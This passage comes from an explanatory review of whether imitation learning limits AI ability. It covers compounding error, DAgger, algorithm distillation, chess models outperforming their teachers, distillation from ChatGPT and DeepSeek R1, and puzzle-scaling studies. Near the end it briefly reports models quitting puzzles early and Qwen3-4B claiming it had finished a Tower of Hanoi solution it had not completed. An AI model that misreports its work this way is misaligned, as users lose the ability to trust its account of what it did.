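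Byrnes says that an ideal imitator, one that used Solomonoff induction, would succeed. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program, keeps those that fit the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. One of these programs is the deep Q network together with its rule for changing its weights. With enough data, the ideal imitator would settle on that program and correctly predict how the network would keep improving. But no real computer can run Solomonoff induction. Training a transformer searches only among possible transformers and settles on one that predicts the recorded moves well.

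So Byrnes's claim is about what real networks can do, and he limits it further. He tells readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or can't lead to superintelligence. In the post, he takes no position on whether current models, which also go through reinforcement learning, still owe most of their ability to imitation, though he said in a comment that he thinks they do. He also accepts that learning from a prompt can reproduce a few steps of weight changes. Future models might therefore match what a group of brilliant people could do in one minute, but not what the same people could do in a sealed building over 100 years.

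### Can written reasoning replace changes to the weights?

A language model can write down a conclusion, read it back and build on it, so its learning isn't limited to a single pass through its layers. The number of successive steps grows with the length of its reasoning. One of Byrnes's readers argued that a model could explain a new concept to itself this way, then use the explanation to understand the next one. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that are especially helpful to it.

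Byrnes answers that such notes are only more text in the prompt, which the model has to process with the same weights each time it produces a token. He proposes a test using linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, whose concepts depend heavily on one another. Developers would train a model on data with everything related to linear algebra removed, then put textbooks on the subject in its prompt. He predicts that the model would fail on hard questions that the books don't directly answer.

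When Byrnes proposed this test, he said that nobody had run it. The reader agreed that current models would fail, and argued only that further scaling might change this. The test would be useful because Byrnes has already predicted the result. But physics, statistics and computer science all use linear algebra, so removing everything related to it would also remove much of the science from a model's training data. If the model failed, the cause might be that it was weaker at science in general.

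### An attempt to copy learning itself

Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind had already tried something like Byrnes's example on a smaller scale. Their 2022 paper, *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, introduced a method with three stages.

1. The researchers run a reinforcement learning algorithm on many versions of a task until it masters each one. They save every observation, action and reward in order, including the early failures.
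2. They train a transformer to predict each action from the history before it, which covers several attempts at the task. The loss is the same as in pretraining, with actions in place of tokens.
3. They freeze the weights and give the transformer a new version of the task with an empty history, which fills up as it acts.

Play improves over the course of each history, so to predict the next action well, the transformer must predict actions that are slightly better than those it has just seen. Laskin and colleagues hoped that it would learn how to improve.

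In one task, the player had to find an invisible key in a 9 × 9 room and then an invisible door. There are 81² = 6,561 combinations of positions. A transformer trained on learning histories from fewer than 2,000 of them came close to perfect play on mostly unseen combinations, with its weights fixed. A transformer trained only on expert play failed to explore and learn in most of the settings. When the prompt contained a record of mediocre play, the expert-trained transformer stayed at about that level, while the one trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly perfect.

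The transformer also needed less experience on a new task than the algorithm it had copied, although the algorithm reached slightly higher final scores. One reason the transformer needed less is that the algorithm ran many players in parallel, and they shared what they learned. Each player therefore improved faster than it could have from its own experience alone, and the transformer copied that pace from the records of single players.

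*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* objects that the tasks were too alike and too simple to require a general learning algorithm. In the simplest task, only the position of the goal changes. A player could succeed with a short rule of going back to where an earlier attempt ended in a reward, and wandering about if none had. This would also explain why the expert-trained transformer failed. Every expert attempt ended in a reward, so the transformer never saw what to do after a failure.

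The result of a test with a ten-armed slot machine is harder to explain as memory. During training, the rewards usually came from odd-numbered arms, but in the test they usually came from even-numbered ones. The transformer still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied, so it had not just learned to prefer odd numbers. But a simple rule such as "try the arms and stay with the one that gives rewards" would also pass the test.

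Byrnes doubts this whole line of research. He compares a later paper's results to watching a friend beat a video game opponent after 20 attempts and then doing it yourself in two, which he says teaches you how to beat that opponent, not how to learn. In the DeepMind experiments, the recorded players had also mastered their tasks, so the transformer had already seen the kind of good play it later needed. Byrnes suggests that researchers stop recording while the teacher is still improving, then check whether the student gets better than anything it saw. He found no such result in the three papers he had read in the field.

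The experiments show that a frozen transformer trained only on imitation can get better at an unfamiliar version of a task by trial and error. But the tasks didn't require it to invent a strategy missing from the recordings, which is what Byrnes's argument is about. A reader reported a small result closer to Byrnes's test. He trained an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory from step to step, to imitate 50 steps of a learning algorithm, and said it kept learning until step 100. Byrnes accepts that a network with a large enough memory of this type could in principle imitate a learner for much longer, but he expects that training it to do so would be impossible in practice.

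### Writing new knowledge into the weights

If frozen weights are the obstacle, developers could keep changing them after a model's release. Ordinary fine-tuning on data from a few days of work tends to fail, because there is too little data to teach the model much and the training can damage older skills. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, which skips fine-tuning and uses a second network to turn a document directly into a small set of changes to the language model's weights.

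These changes take the form of a LoRA adapter. Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights. An adapter adds the product of two narrow tables to a large one, instead of altering each entry separately. For example, a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter made from a 4,096 × 8 table and an 8 × 4,096 table has 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

Byrnes likes the idea but doesn't count it as real continual learning. His standard is AlphaZero, which kept building new knowledge on what it had already learned, and storing the contents of a document is much less than that. Even if an improved version met his standard, it would not refute his claim about imitation, because a separate procedure would be changing the weights. But it would make the claim less important, since developers could add that procedure to a model that first learned by imitation.

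### Notes passed from one model to the next

Developers could also leave the weights unchanged and have models write better notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes that a model write two kinds of notes at the end of each task. Short memories, such as "this company prefers German", stay in the prompt permanently, while longer documentation goes into files that the model can open when needed. Programming assistants already work roughly this way, but they often save irrelevant details or mention a memory where it doesn't belong.

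The post gives the example of a model that can hold 1 million tokens in its prompt and needs half of that for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens after each, it will fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can inherit the notes, shorten them and continue. If the model saved only 1,000 tokens a day, filling that half would take 500 days.

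Developers could also train models to write useful notes. One copy of the model would finish a task and write notes, other copies would use those notes on further tasks, and the reward would depend on how well all the copies did. Most of the further tasks would be similar to the first, but some would be unrelated, to teach the model when to ignore its notes. A penalty for length would keep the notes short. This is an untested sketch, and according to the post, real gains in intelligence would still come only with each new model.

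Byrnes objects that a note helps only a reader who can understand it. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database of modern textbooks and asking him to design a cheaper laser scanner. The man could look up any fact about lasers, but would need years of study before he understood it. Current models have learned far more than he has, so they can already interpret notes about most existing subjects. Byrnes expects them to get stuck in a field that nobody has invented yet.

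The disagreement is therefore partly about how often useful work requires new concepts. A model that answers a company's phones may need only notes about the company's customers and rules. One of Byrnes's critics thinks that even automated AI research could make a lot of progress with concepts people have already developed. If a model did begin a new field, the developer could train the next model on its notes. That training would put the new concepts in the next model's weights, which is the kind of learning that Byrnes says notes can't replace.

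## Can a learner outdo its demonstrators?

A learner that only copies has to match its demonstrator before it can do better, and on long tasks even matching is difficult. A small mistake can put the learner in a situation the demonstrator never faced, so the demonstrations don't show how to recover. Researchers call this compounding error and have studied it mostly in games and robotics, where a task may take hundreds of actions and each action changes what comes next.

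### A kart that falls off the track

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) used behaviour cloning to train a program to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart. A person drove laps of a track that floats in space, and the program learned to predict the person's steering from the picture on the screen. When the program drove by itself, it kept falling off the track, and adding more laps to the training data didn't help. The person's laps were nearly all alike, so the program had little chance to learn how to recover from its own mistakes.

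In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The learner sometimes got stuck right against an obstacle, because no demonstration showed what to do there.

### How quickly the errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the losses of a learner that copies its demonstrator can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task takes *T* steps and the learner loses one point for each wrong step. In situations the demonstrator encounters, the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the learner would lose *T*ε points on average, or one point for 100 steps and a 1% error rate.

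Now suppose that after its first mistake the learner is lost and gets every later step wrong too. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short calculation for this case. The first mistake comes at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1), and it costs that step and all the remaining ones, which is *T* − *t* + 1 points. Adding up over all the steps gives:

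expected loss = *T*ε + (*T* − 1)ε(1 − ε) + (*T* − 2)ε(1 − ε)² + … + ε(1 − ε)^(*T*−1)

With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the learner now loses about 37 points instead of one. When errors are rarer, it is easier to see that the loss grows with roughly the square of the number of steps. At an error rate of 0.01%, the expected loss is about 0.5 points over 100 steps and about 48 over 1,000, so the learner loses nearly a hundred times as much on a task ten times as long.

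Ross and Bagnell's general bound is slightly more pessimistic:

extra loss compared with the demonstrator ≤ *T*²ε

For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 100 points, which is the whole task. It is higher than 37 because ε is an average over all the steps, and the mistakes may come at the worst time. For example, a learner might always get the first step wrong but make no other mistakes in the situations the demonstrator encounters. Its error rate would average 1% over the 100 steps, but it could lose all 100 points.

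### Labelling the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects advice about the situations the learner gets into.

1. The demonstrator does the task, and the learner trains on the recordings by behaviour cloning.
2. The learner does the task itself. For every situation it reaches, the demonstrator says what the right action would have been.
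3. The developers add these answers to the earlier recordings and train a new learner on the whole collection.
4. They repeat the second and third steps, usually many times.

The bound for a learner trained this way is *uT*ε plus a constant. Here ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it encounters, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.

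To see where this comes from, imagine that the demonstrator does the whole task, then hands the first step to the learner, then the first two steps, and so on. Each handover gives the learner one more step, which it gets wrong with average probability ε. A mistake at that step does at most *u* damage because the demonstrator does the rest. After *T* handovers the learner is doing the whole task, and the total damage is at most *uT*ε.

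If the demonstrator can repair any mistake while losing only three points, the bound for 100 steps and a 1% error rate is 3 × 100 × 0.01, or three points, instead of 100. But if a mistake ruins the rest of the task no matter who takes over, *u* is 100 and the bound is again 100 points. DAgger therefore helps most when recovery is possible. A 1% error rate may also be harder to achieve with DAgger, because the situations the learner gets itself into are more varied than the demonstrator's.

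In the kart game, Ross and colleagues ran one lap per round. The program almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., where a stage was about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, Mario travelled about 3,000 units on average after 20 rounds. He got slightly further when the demonstrator took the controls part of the time in the early rounds, possibly because he then spent less of those rounds stuck in one place.

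In another test of DAgger, a program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess for one letter to help with the next. It got 83.6% of letters right when trained with behaviour cloning and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain was small, which makes sense because the program relied mostly on the image of each letter, so a wrong guess did little harm to the next one.

DAgger's main drawback is that the demonstrator has to keep answering questions, which can be expensive or impossible. Most developers still train on fixed recordings.

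### When the square is unavoidable

DAgger's bound leaves open whether a better algorithm could avoid a loss that grows with *T*² on tasks where mistakes are hard to repair. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid it on all such tasks. They constructed tasks in which the demonstrations miss some situations. When the learner reaches one of these, it has no information about what the demonstrator would do or where any action leads, so it has to guess, and a wrong guess has lasting consequences. With *S* possible situations and *N* demonstrations, the worst-case loss is proportional to *ST*²/*N*, even if the learner can query the demonstrator during training. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate, so DAgger is no improvement on the hardest tasks.

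The learner can do better if it knows what its actions lead to. A driver who knows how steering moves the car can plan a way back to the road after leaving it, even without having seen anyone do so. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, proved that with this knowledge the worst-case loss grows with *T*^1.5 instead of *T*². For a task of *T* = 100 steps, the factor is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

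The 2021 paper also compares imitation with reinforcement learning. In the worst case, a copier's loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, while a reinforcement learner's loss falls in inverse proportion to the square root of its number of attempts. To reduce the loss tenfold, the copier needs ten times as many demonstrations, while the reinforcement learner needs a hundred times as many attempts. A good teacher is therefore very valuable. But the copier's loss is its distance from the demonstrator's performance, while the reinforcement learner's is its distance from the best possible performance.

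### When the square disappears

The tasks that are hardest for behaviour cloning may have little in common with writing text. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which behaviour cloning's error doesn't grow with the square of the task's length, even when the learner can't ask the demonstrator anything.

Earlier analyses counted wrong actions one by one. Foster and colleagues instead consider a complete run of the task and ask how likely the learner and the demonstrator are to disagree at least once. Until they first disagree, they are in exactly the same situations. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the probability of a disagreement is therefore the same whether the learner or the demonstrator is acting. This means that recordings of the demonstrator are enough to estimate how often the learner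 will go astray. The bound is:

extra loss ≤ (the most points a run can earn) × (the probability of at least one disagreement)

If a run of 100 steps can earn at most 100 points and the learner has a 1% chance of disagreeing with the demonstrator at least once during the run, the learner loses at most one point on average. This is a much stricter standard than a 1% error rate at each step, but Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed to reach it does not have to grow with the length of the task.

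The proof assumes that developers train with the penalty −log *p*, the same loss used in pretraining. It also assumes that the learner uses the same weights at every step, so that what it learns from one step can help with the others, and that some setting of those weights reproduces the demonstrator exactly. If each step had its own weights, a longer task would require more demonstrations, and the error could again grow with the square of the task's length.

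A language model meets the first two requirements. It also has an advantage over the kart because the effect of each action is known in advance. Choosing a token simply adds it to the text. This is no longer true when the model operates a computer and has to wait for the result. Its training text also includes many examples of people noticing and correcting mistakes, whereas the kart's demonstrations had very few.

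The other assumptions fit text less well. People do not always write the same next word in the same situation. Foster and colleagues prove that when demonstrators vary like this, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length, although it grows only in proportion to the length if no single action matters much. A model also probably cannot reproduce human writers exactly, whatever its weights, and length can then matter again, depending on the form of the mismatch.

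The researchers tested the theory with trained networks as demonstrators. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copier noticeably worse. In a third task, which resembled language more closely, a transformer had to finish strings of brackets by closing each one in the right order. The copier got worse at this as the strings grew longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the more complex weights a network needs to handle longer strings, rather than to one error causing others. For language models, the theory removes one general reason to expect failure on long tasks, but it does not guarantee success.

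Asking the demonstrator can still help for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated random pattern. A learner with only recordings has to learn the whole pattern, but one that uses DAgger can skip learning the first step and learn how to recover at the second, which takes very few questions.

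### Why a robot is harder to train than a language model

A language model can choose exactly the right token, but a robot controller has to output numbers, such as the angle of a joint, and these are almost always slightly off. The probability of at least one disagreement with the demonstrator is then close to 100%, so the bound Foster and colleagues derived gives no useful guarantee.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a robot's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an error of 1 millimetre that grows by 10% at each step reaches nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. This can happen even when the machine is stable, meaning that small disturbances die away by themselves, and the demonstrator's movements are smooth and predictable.

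The learner's own corrections cause the trouble. The proof uses two machines that respond differently to the same controls. The demonstrator steadies each machine with corrections that suit it, but the recordings contain too little information to tell which machine the learner has. A correction that steadies one machine makes the other unstable. The learner could avoid this by doing nothing, since either machine settles down if left alone, but then it would not be copying the demonstrator. In a simulation of such a machine, doing nothing led to larger errors at first, but in the end both doing nothing and applying random inputs worked better than any of the controllers trained by imitation.

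The proof covers any method that learns from recordings alone and produces a smooth, predictable controller that reacts only to the current situation. Robot developers already use two methods that it does not cover. In action chunking, the controller predicts several actions at once and carries them all out before taking a new observation. A diffusion policy produces an action by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, much as an image generator makes a picture. In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, ordinary behaviour cloning built up large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and a diffusion policy with chunks of four or eight actions did better still.

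Developers usually justify diffusion policies by saying that people do the same task in different ways, and that a simple controller would average those ways into something useless. Simchowitz and colleagues' result suggests that such policies can also help when a single demonstrator does the task in only one way.

More varied demonstrations help too. The researchers prove that even simple behaviour cloning works, with limited compounding of errors, if the recordings cover a wide enough range of positions around the demonstrator's usual path and the demonstrator's corrections keep the machine steady. This fits the kart example, where nearly identical laps left the learner unprepared for the edge of the track. But if disturbances can grow by themselves, as they do when someone balances a broom on one finger, any method that relies only on recordings has exponential error in the worst case.

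Real robots do better than these worst cases might suggest. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot trained largely by imitation could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. Later that year the company added practice, in which people took over when the robot went wrong, much as in DAgger, and the robot also learned from how well its own attempts turned out. The company said this made the robot faster and more reliable at tasks such as making espresso and assembling boxes. If so, demonstrations alone were enough for a robot to work in unfamiliar homes, but not for it to perform at its best.

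### Chess players who outvote their own mistakes

These bounds all measure how far a learner falls short of its demonstrator. But a learner can also do better than its demonstrators if it has many of them and they make different mistakes. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with chess.

Researchers trained transformers with 50 million weights to predict the next move in games people played on the website Lichess. The models saw only the moves and the final result, written as text, without the rules or a picture of the board. Each model learned from players below a certain rating, and the researchers then measured the model's rating in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

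| Highest-rated player in the training data | The model's rating at the lowest temperature |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No improvement on its best teachers |

The first model's gain is large. By the usual chess rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000.

The improvement depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model picks from its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as it predicts people would. At lower temperatures, it favours the most likely moves more strongly. The usual method is to raise each probability to the power 1/temperature and then rescale the results so they add up to 100%.

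Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and 15% choose each of four bad moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time, like the players it learned from. At 0.5 it does so 64% of the time, and near 0 it does so almost always, because the best move is the players' most common choice. The lowest temperature that Zhang and colleagues used was 0.001.

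They also prove that low temperature is necessary in their simplified setting. At a temperature of 1, a perfectly trained model plays like the average of its teachers, so it can't score higher than the best of them. At low temperature, either of two kinds of teaching is enough for the model to outperform its teachers. In one, a single teacher knows the best move but sometimes picks at random. In the other, each of several teachers plays well in a different kind of position and randomly elsewhere.

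Voting works only if the players' mistakes differ. If 40% of players find the best move but the other 60% all make the same mistake, a model run at low temperature makes that mistake every time and plays worse than the average player. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not improve on them because the games lacked diversity.

Most of the benefit came from a small share of positions. A weak player may play reasonably for much of a game and then lose it with one blunder. Other players would probably have blundered elsewhere, so the vote removes many of these blunders in the positions that decide games.

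The experiment also required some generalisation. The proofs assume that every teacher could be asked about every position, but after about 15 moves most chess games are unlike any game played before. The model therefore can't count votes for the exact position and has to combine what players did in similar ones. Zhang and colleagues looked at its internal state and found that it grouped positions partly by which side was winning.

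The model improves on each individual teacher, but this is only a limited kind of discovery. It plays the best move because that move was already the most popular choice in similar positions. If almost nobody in the training data would choose the strongest move, voting won't select it. This result is therefore compatible with Sutton's argument that discovery requires testing new ideas.

### Copying a stronger model

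A learner can also copy a demonstrator far more capable than itself. Early in 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed the results were almost as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim.

Researchers collected ChatGPT's answers from public sources, including about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online. They then fine-tuned models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of this material. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

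On automatic tests of exam questions, factual questions and programming problems, however, the copies were no better than the same models before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. Training them on more of ChatGPT's answers did not help. The copies had learned to follow instructions and to sound like ChatGPT, but not to be right as often. In one example, ChatGPT and a copy each explained the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the copy's was completely wrong. A crowd worker who did not know the subject could easily have missed this.

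Gudibande and colleagues think ChatGPT's broader ability came from its pretraining, and that a fine-tuning set a thousand times smaller could not make up the difference. Starting with a larger model helped much more than adding more answers to copy.

Copying did work when the target was narrow. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of one factual test. A model fine-tuned on these became much more accurate on that test and came close to ChatGPT's score. This supports the view that each ability needs its own training data. The broad collection contained few examples on any one subject, but every example showed ChatGPT's style, so the copies learned the style best.

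The chess models succeeded after training from scratch on chess alone, with a huge number of demonstrations from many players whose mistakes could cancel out. The ChatGPT copies had one teacher and comparatively few examples. Lowering the temperature could remove some of that teacher's random errors, but it could not supply knowledge the copies had never learned.

The 2023 experiments copied finished answers from a model that did not reason at length before replying. More recently, developers have also copied the reasoning. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's output. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1, many of them with the steps written out. The smaller models became much better at competition mathematics and programming, without any reinforcement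 learning of their own at that stage.

This time, imitation clearly passed on ability as well as style. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which also found that imitation works better on narrower targets and with stronger starting models. The written steps probably helped too, because they show how to reach an answer, and a learner can reuse a method on new problems more easily than a fact. But the smaller models still scored below R1 on the mathematics and programming tests that DeepSeek reported.

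## Does a skill survive when a familiar task is altered?

A model that has learned a method rather than a set of answers should still be able to use it when the task changes slightly. Researchers test this by keeping the procedure and changing either surface details, such as the names in a story problem, or one rule, such as the number base in a sum. A lower score on the altered version than on the original suggests that the model relied on the familiar form.

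A score can also fall because the altered task is harder or because the model misunderstood the new rule. The model's score on the familiar version may also have been too high because its training data contained the same problems.

### Addition in base 9 and chess with swapped pieces

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) created what they called counterfactual tasks by altering one rule in each of 11 tasks. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and early versions of Claude and PaLM-2, all now long out of date. In the arithmetic task, each model added 1,000 pairs of two-digit numbers in each of five bases. The researchers also checked whether the models understood the bases by asking which number comes next (in base 9, 10 comes after 8).

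| GPT-4's accuracy | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the next number | 98% | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Adding, no examples in the prompt | 60% | 39% | 98% | 57% | 74% |
| Adding, 1 example | 97% | 48% | Over 99% | 26% | 49% |
| Adding, 16 examples | Over 99% | 88% | Over 99% | 87% | 89% |

GPT-4 usually understood what base 9 was, but often couldn't add in it. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest to base 10, yet GPT-4 did worst in them when it had no examples. Bases 8 and 16 probably appear more often in training text because programmers use them. Familiarity seems to have mattered more than closeness, as it did for the shift ciphers in *Embers of Autoregression*.

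The last row gives more support to the view that models learn procedures. Sixteen worked sums are far too few to teach addition from scratch, so GPT-4 must already have had most of the method and needed help applying it. Wu and colleagues instead stress that the improvement was levelling off while a gap remained.

In the chess task, GPT-4 had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal. It was right 88% of the time with the pieces in their usual places. When the researchers swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops, its accuracy fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though it correctly answered every question about the pieces' new starting squares.

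Other alterations reduced accuracy less. In a logic task, the researchers replaced sensible premises with false ones like "All corgis are reptiles" and asked what followed. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 99% to 83%. In most of the tasks, the models did better than chance on the altered version, and models that did well on the usual version tended to do well on the altered one too. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

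### School problems with new names and numbers

Changing the number base changes a rule. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested a gentler change in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them.

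They also made harder versions by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. The longest version adds another price cut after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, so the same call costs $18.

A last version added a statement that sounds relevant but isn't. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

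| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

The paper became well known for the claim that models do worse when only the names and numbers change, but this is its weakest result. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that many of the differences were not statistically significant. A test of 100 questions is short. If a model has a 79% chance of getting each question right, luck alone makes its score vary with a standard deviation of about 4 points:

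√(0.79 × 0.21 / 100) ≈ 0.04

Gemma2-9B averaged 79%, and its scores on the 50 tests had a standard deviation of 3 points. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drop is not significant under their critics' assumptions. They reject those assumptions, arguing that someone who truly understood a problem would get every version of it right, so luck would play no part.

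The drops in the last two columns are too large to be due to chance. But extra clauses make a problem harder, so a drop there doesn't by itself show that a model is reciting. Drops caused by irrelevant statements are more informative, because those statements don't change the correct calculation. Even showing Llama-3-8B eight worked examples in which the solver ignored such a statement made no difference.

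But some of these statements also confuse people. One question asks how much Liam should pay "now, assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". Schoolchildren learn that every number in a word problem is there for a reason, so some would surely apply the 10%, as o1-preview did.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the stronger ones already had little trouble with new numbers or extra clauses. The templates are public, so later models may have trained on them, and a high score from a 2026 model would be hard to interpret.

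### Puzzles that grow

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, some of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tests a form of length generalisation. They gave reasoning models four puzzles, keeping the rules the same and changing only the size of the problem. A program checked every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^*n* − 1 moves |
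| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one gap, by sliding or jumping forwards | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there | 11 crossings for 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top ones | Depends on the arrangement |

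A simple method solves the Tower of Hanoi. To move eight disks, you move the top seven to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the seven on top of it. You move the seven in the same way, and so on down to one. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so seven disks take 127 moves and eight take 2 × 127 + 1 = 255.

The researchers tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly with 25 attempts at each size. Claude solved five disks almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and beyond a certain size they hardly ever succeeded. The same collapse occurred on every puzzle, though at different sizes. The researchers also ran versions of Claude and DeepSeek that don't reason at length before answering. These did as well as the reasoning versions or better on small puzzles and worse on medium ones, and they collapsed too.

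The reasoning models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, but just before the collapse they began to use fewer, even though most attempts ended well below the limit of 64,000.

The most important result on whether the models were reciting came from a test in which Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt. The models only had to carry it out, but they still failed at about the same puzzle size. Claude got more than 100 moves right in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, yet it broke a rule of River Crossing within about five crossings. The researchers suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would fit the view that models reproduce familiar kinds of task, but they had no counts from the training data to support this suggestion.

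### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The paper drew wide press coverage and a quick reply. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote largely with Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. His strongest point was that the models had scored zero on some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. The boat held three people, and six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat that size.

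Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limit on the Tower of Hanoi. At about 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk solution takes some 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit, but an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550. He accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. Some had written that they would stop "to avoid making this too long".

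Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper, dropping River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They kept their main conclusion because the models had made illegal moves early on. In an eight-disk puzzle, the first mistake typically came around move 40. Cutting an answer short doesn't explain an illegal move, such as putting a large disk on a small one.

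In his other experiment, Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. Several did this with very high accuracy, though he says he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The results show that the models could state the method. But the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses, so they may have recalled the program from their training data, and this test can't establish whether they reasoned it out.

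A sudden collapse doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the method, either. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, would finish five disks (31 moves) in 73% of attempts, seven disks in 28%, eight in 8% and ten in almost none. Errors compound in the same way in imitation learning.

Shojaee and colleagues tested part of this explanation by running DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero, which removes the random choice of tokens. The model still collapsed, slightly earlier. A constant error rate also wouldn't explain why Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. So a constant error rate probably explains only part of the collapse.

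### What remained after the reruns

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each puzzle size. They used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, and Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because with four places in the boat, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others over one pair at a time, and no actor is ever without their own agent. Repeating this step takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. Gemini found the puzzle much harder with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Gemini's results do show that a long answer alone doesn't make a model fail. It also had little difficulty with boats for two, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed with three pairs and a boat that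 size, so that failure was specific to certain models.

On the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, Gemini began to fail at around eight disks even when output limits were irrelevant. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the last one had reached. Two copies of Gemini working together had trouble with as few as four disks. They rarely broke the rules but often moved the same disks back and forth without end.

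*BeyondBench* (2025), a set of generated reasoning problems, describes one such failure by the small model Qwen3-4B, which was answering a seven-disk puzzle without its reasoning mode. The model made its first illegal move at step 23, then made more, and reported at step 63 that it had finished, although the shortest solution takes 127 steps. It seems to have lost track of where the disks were.

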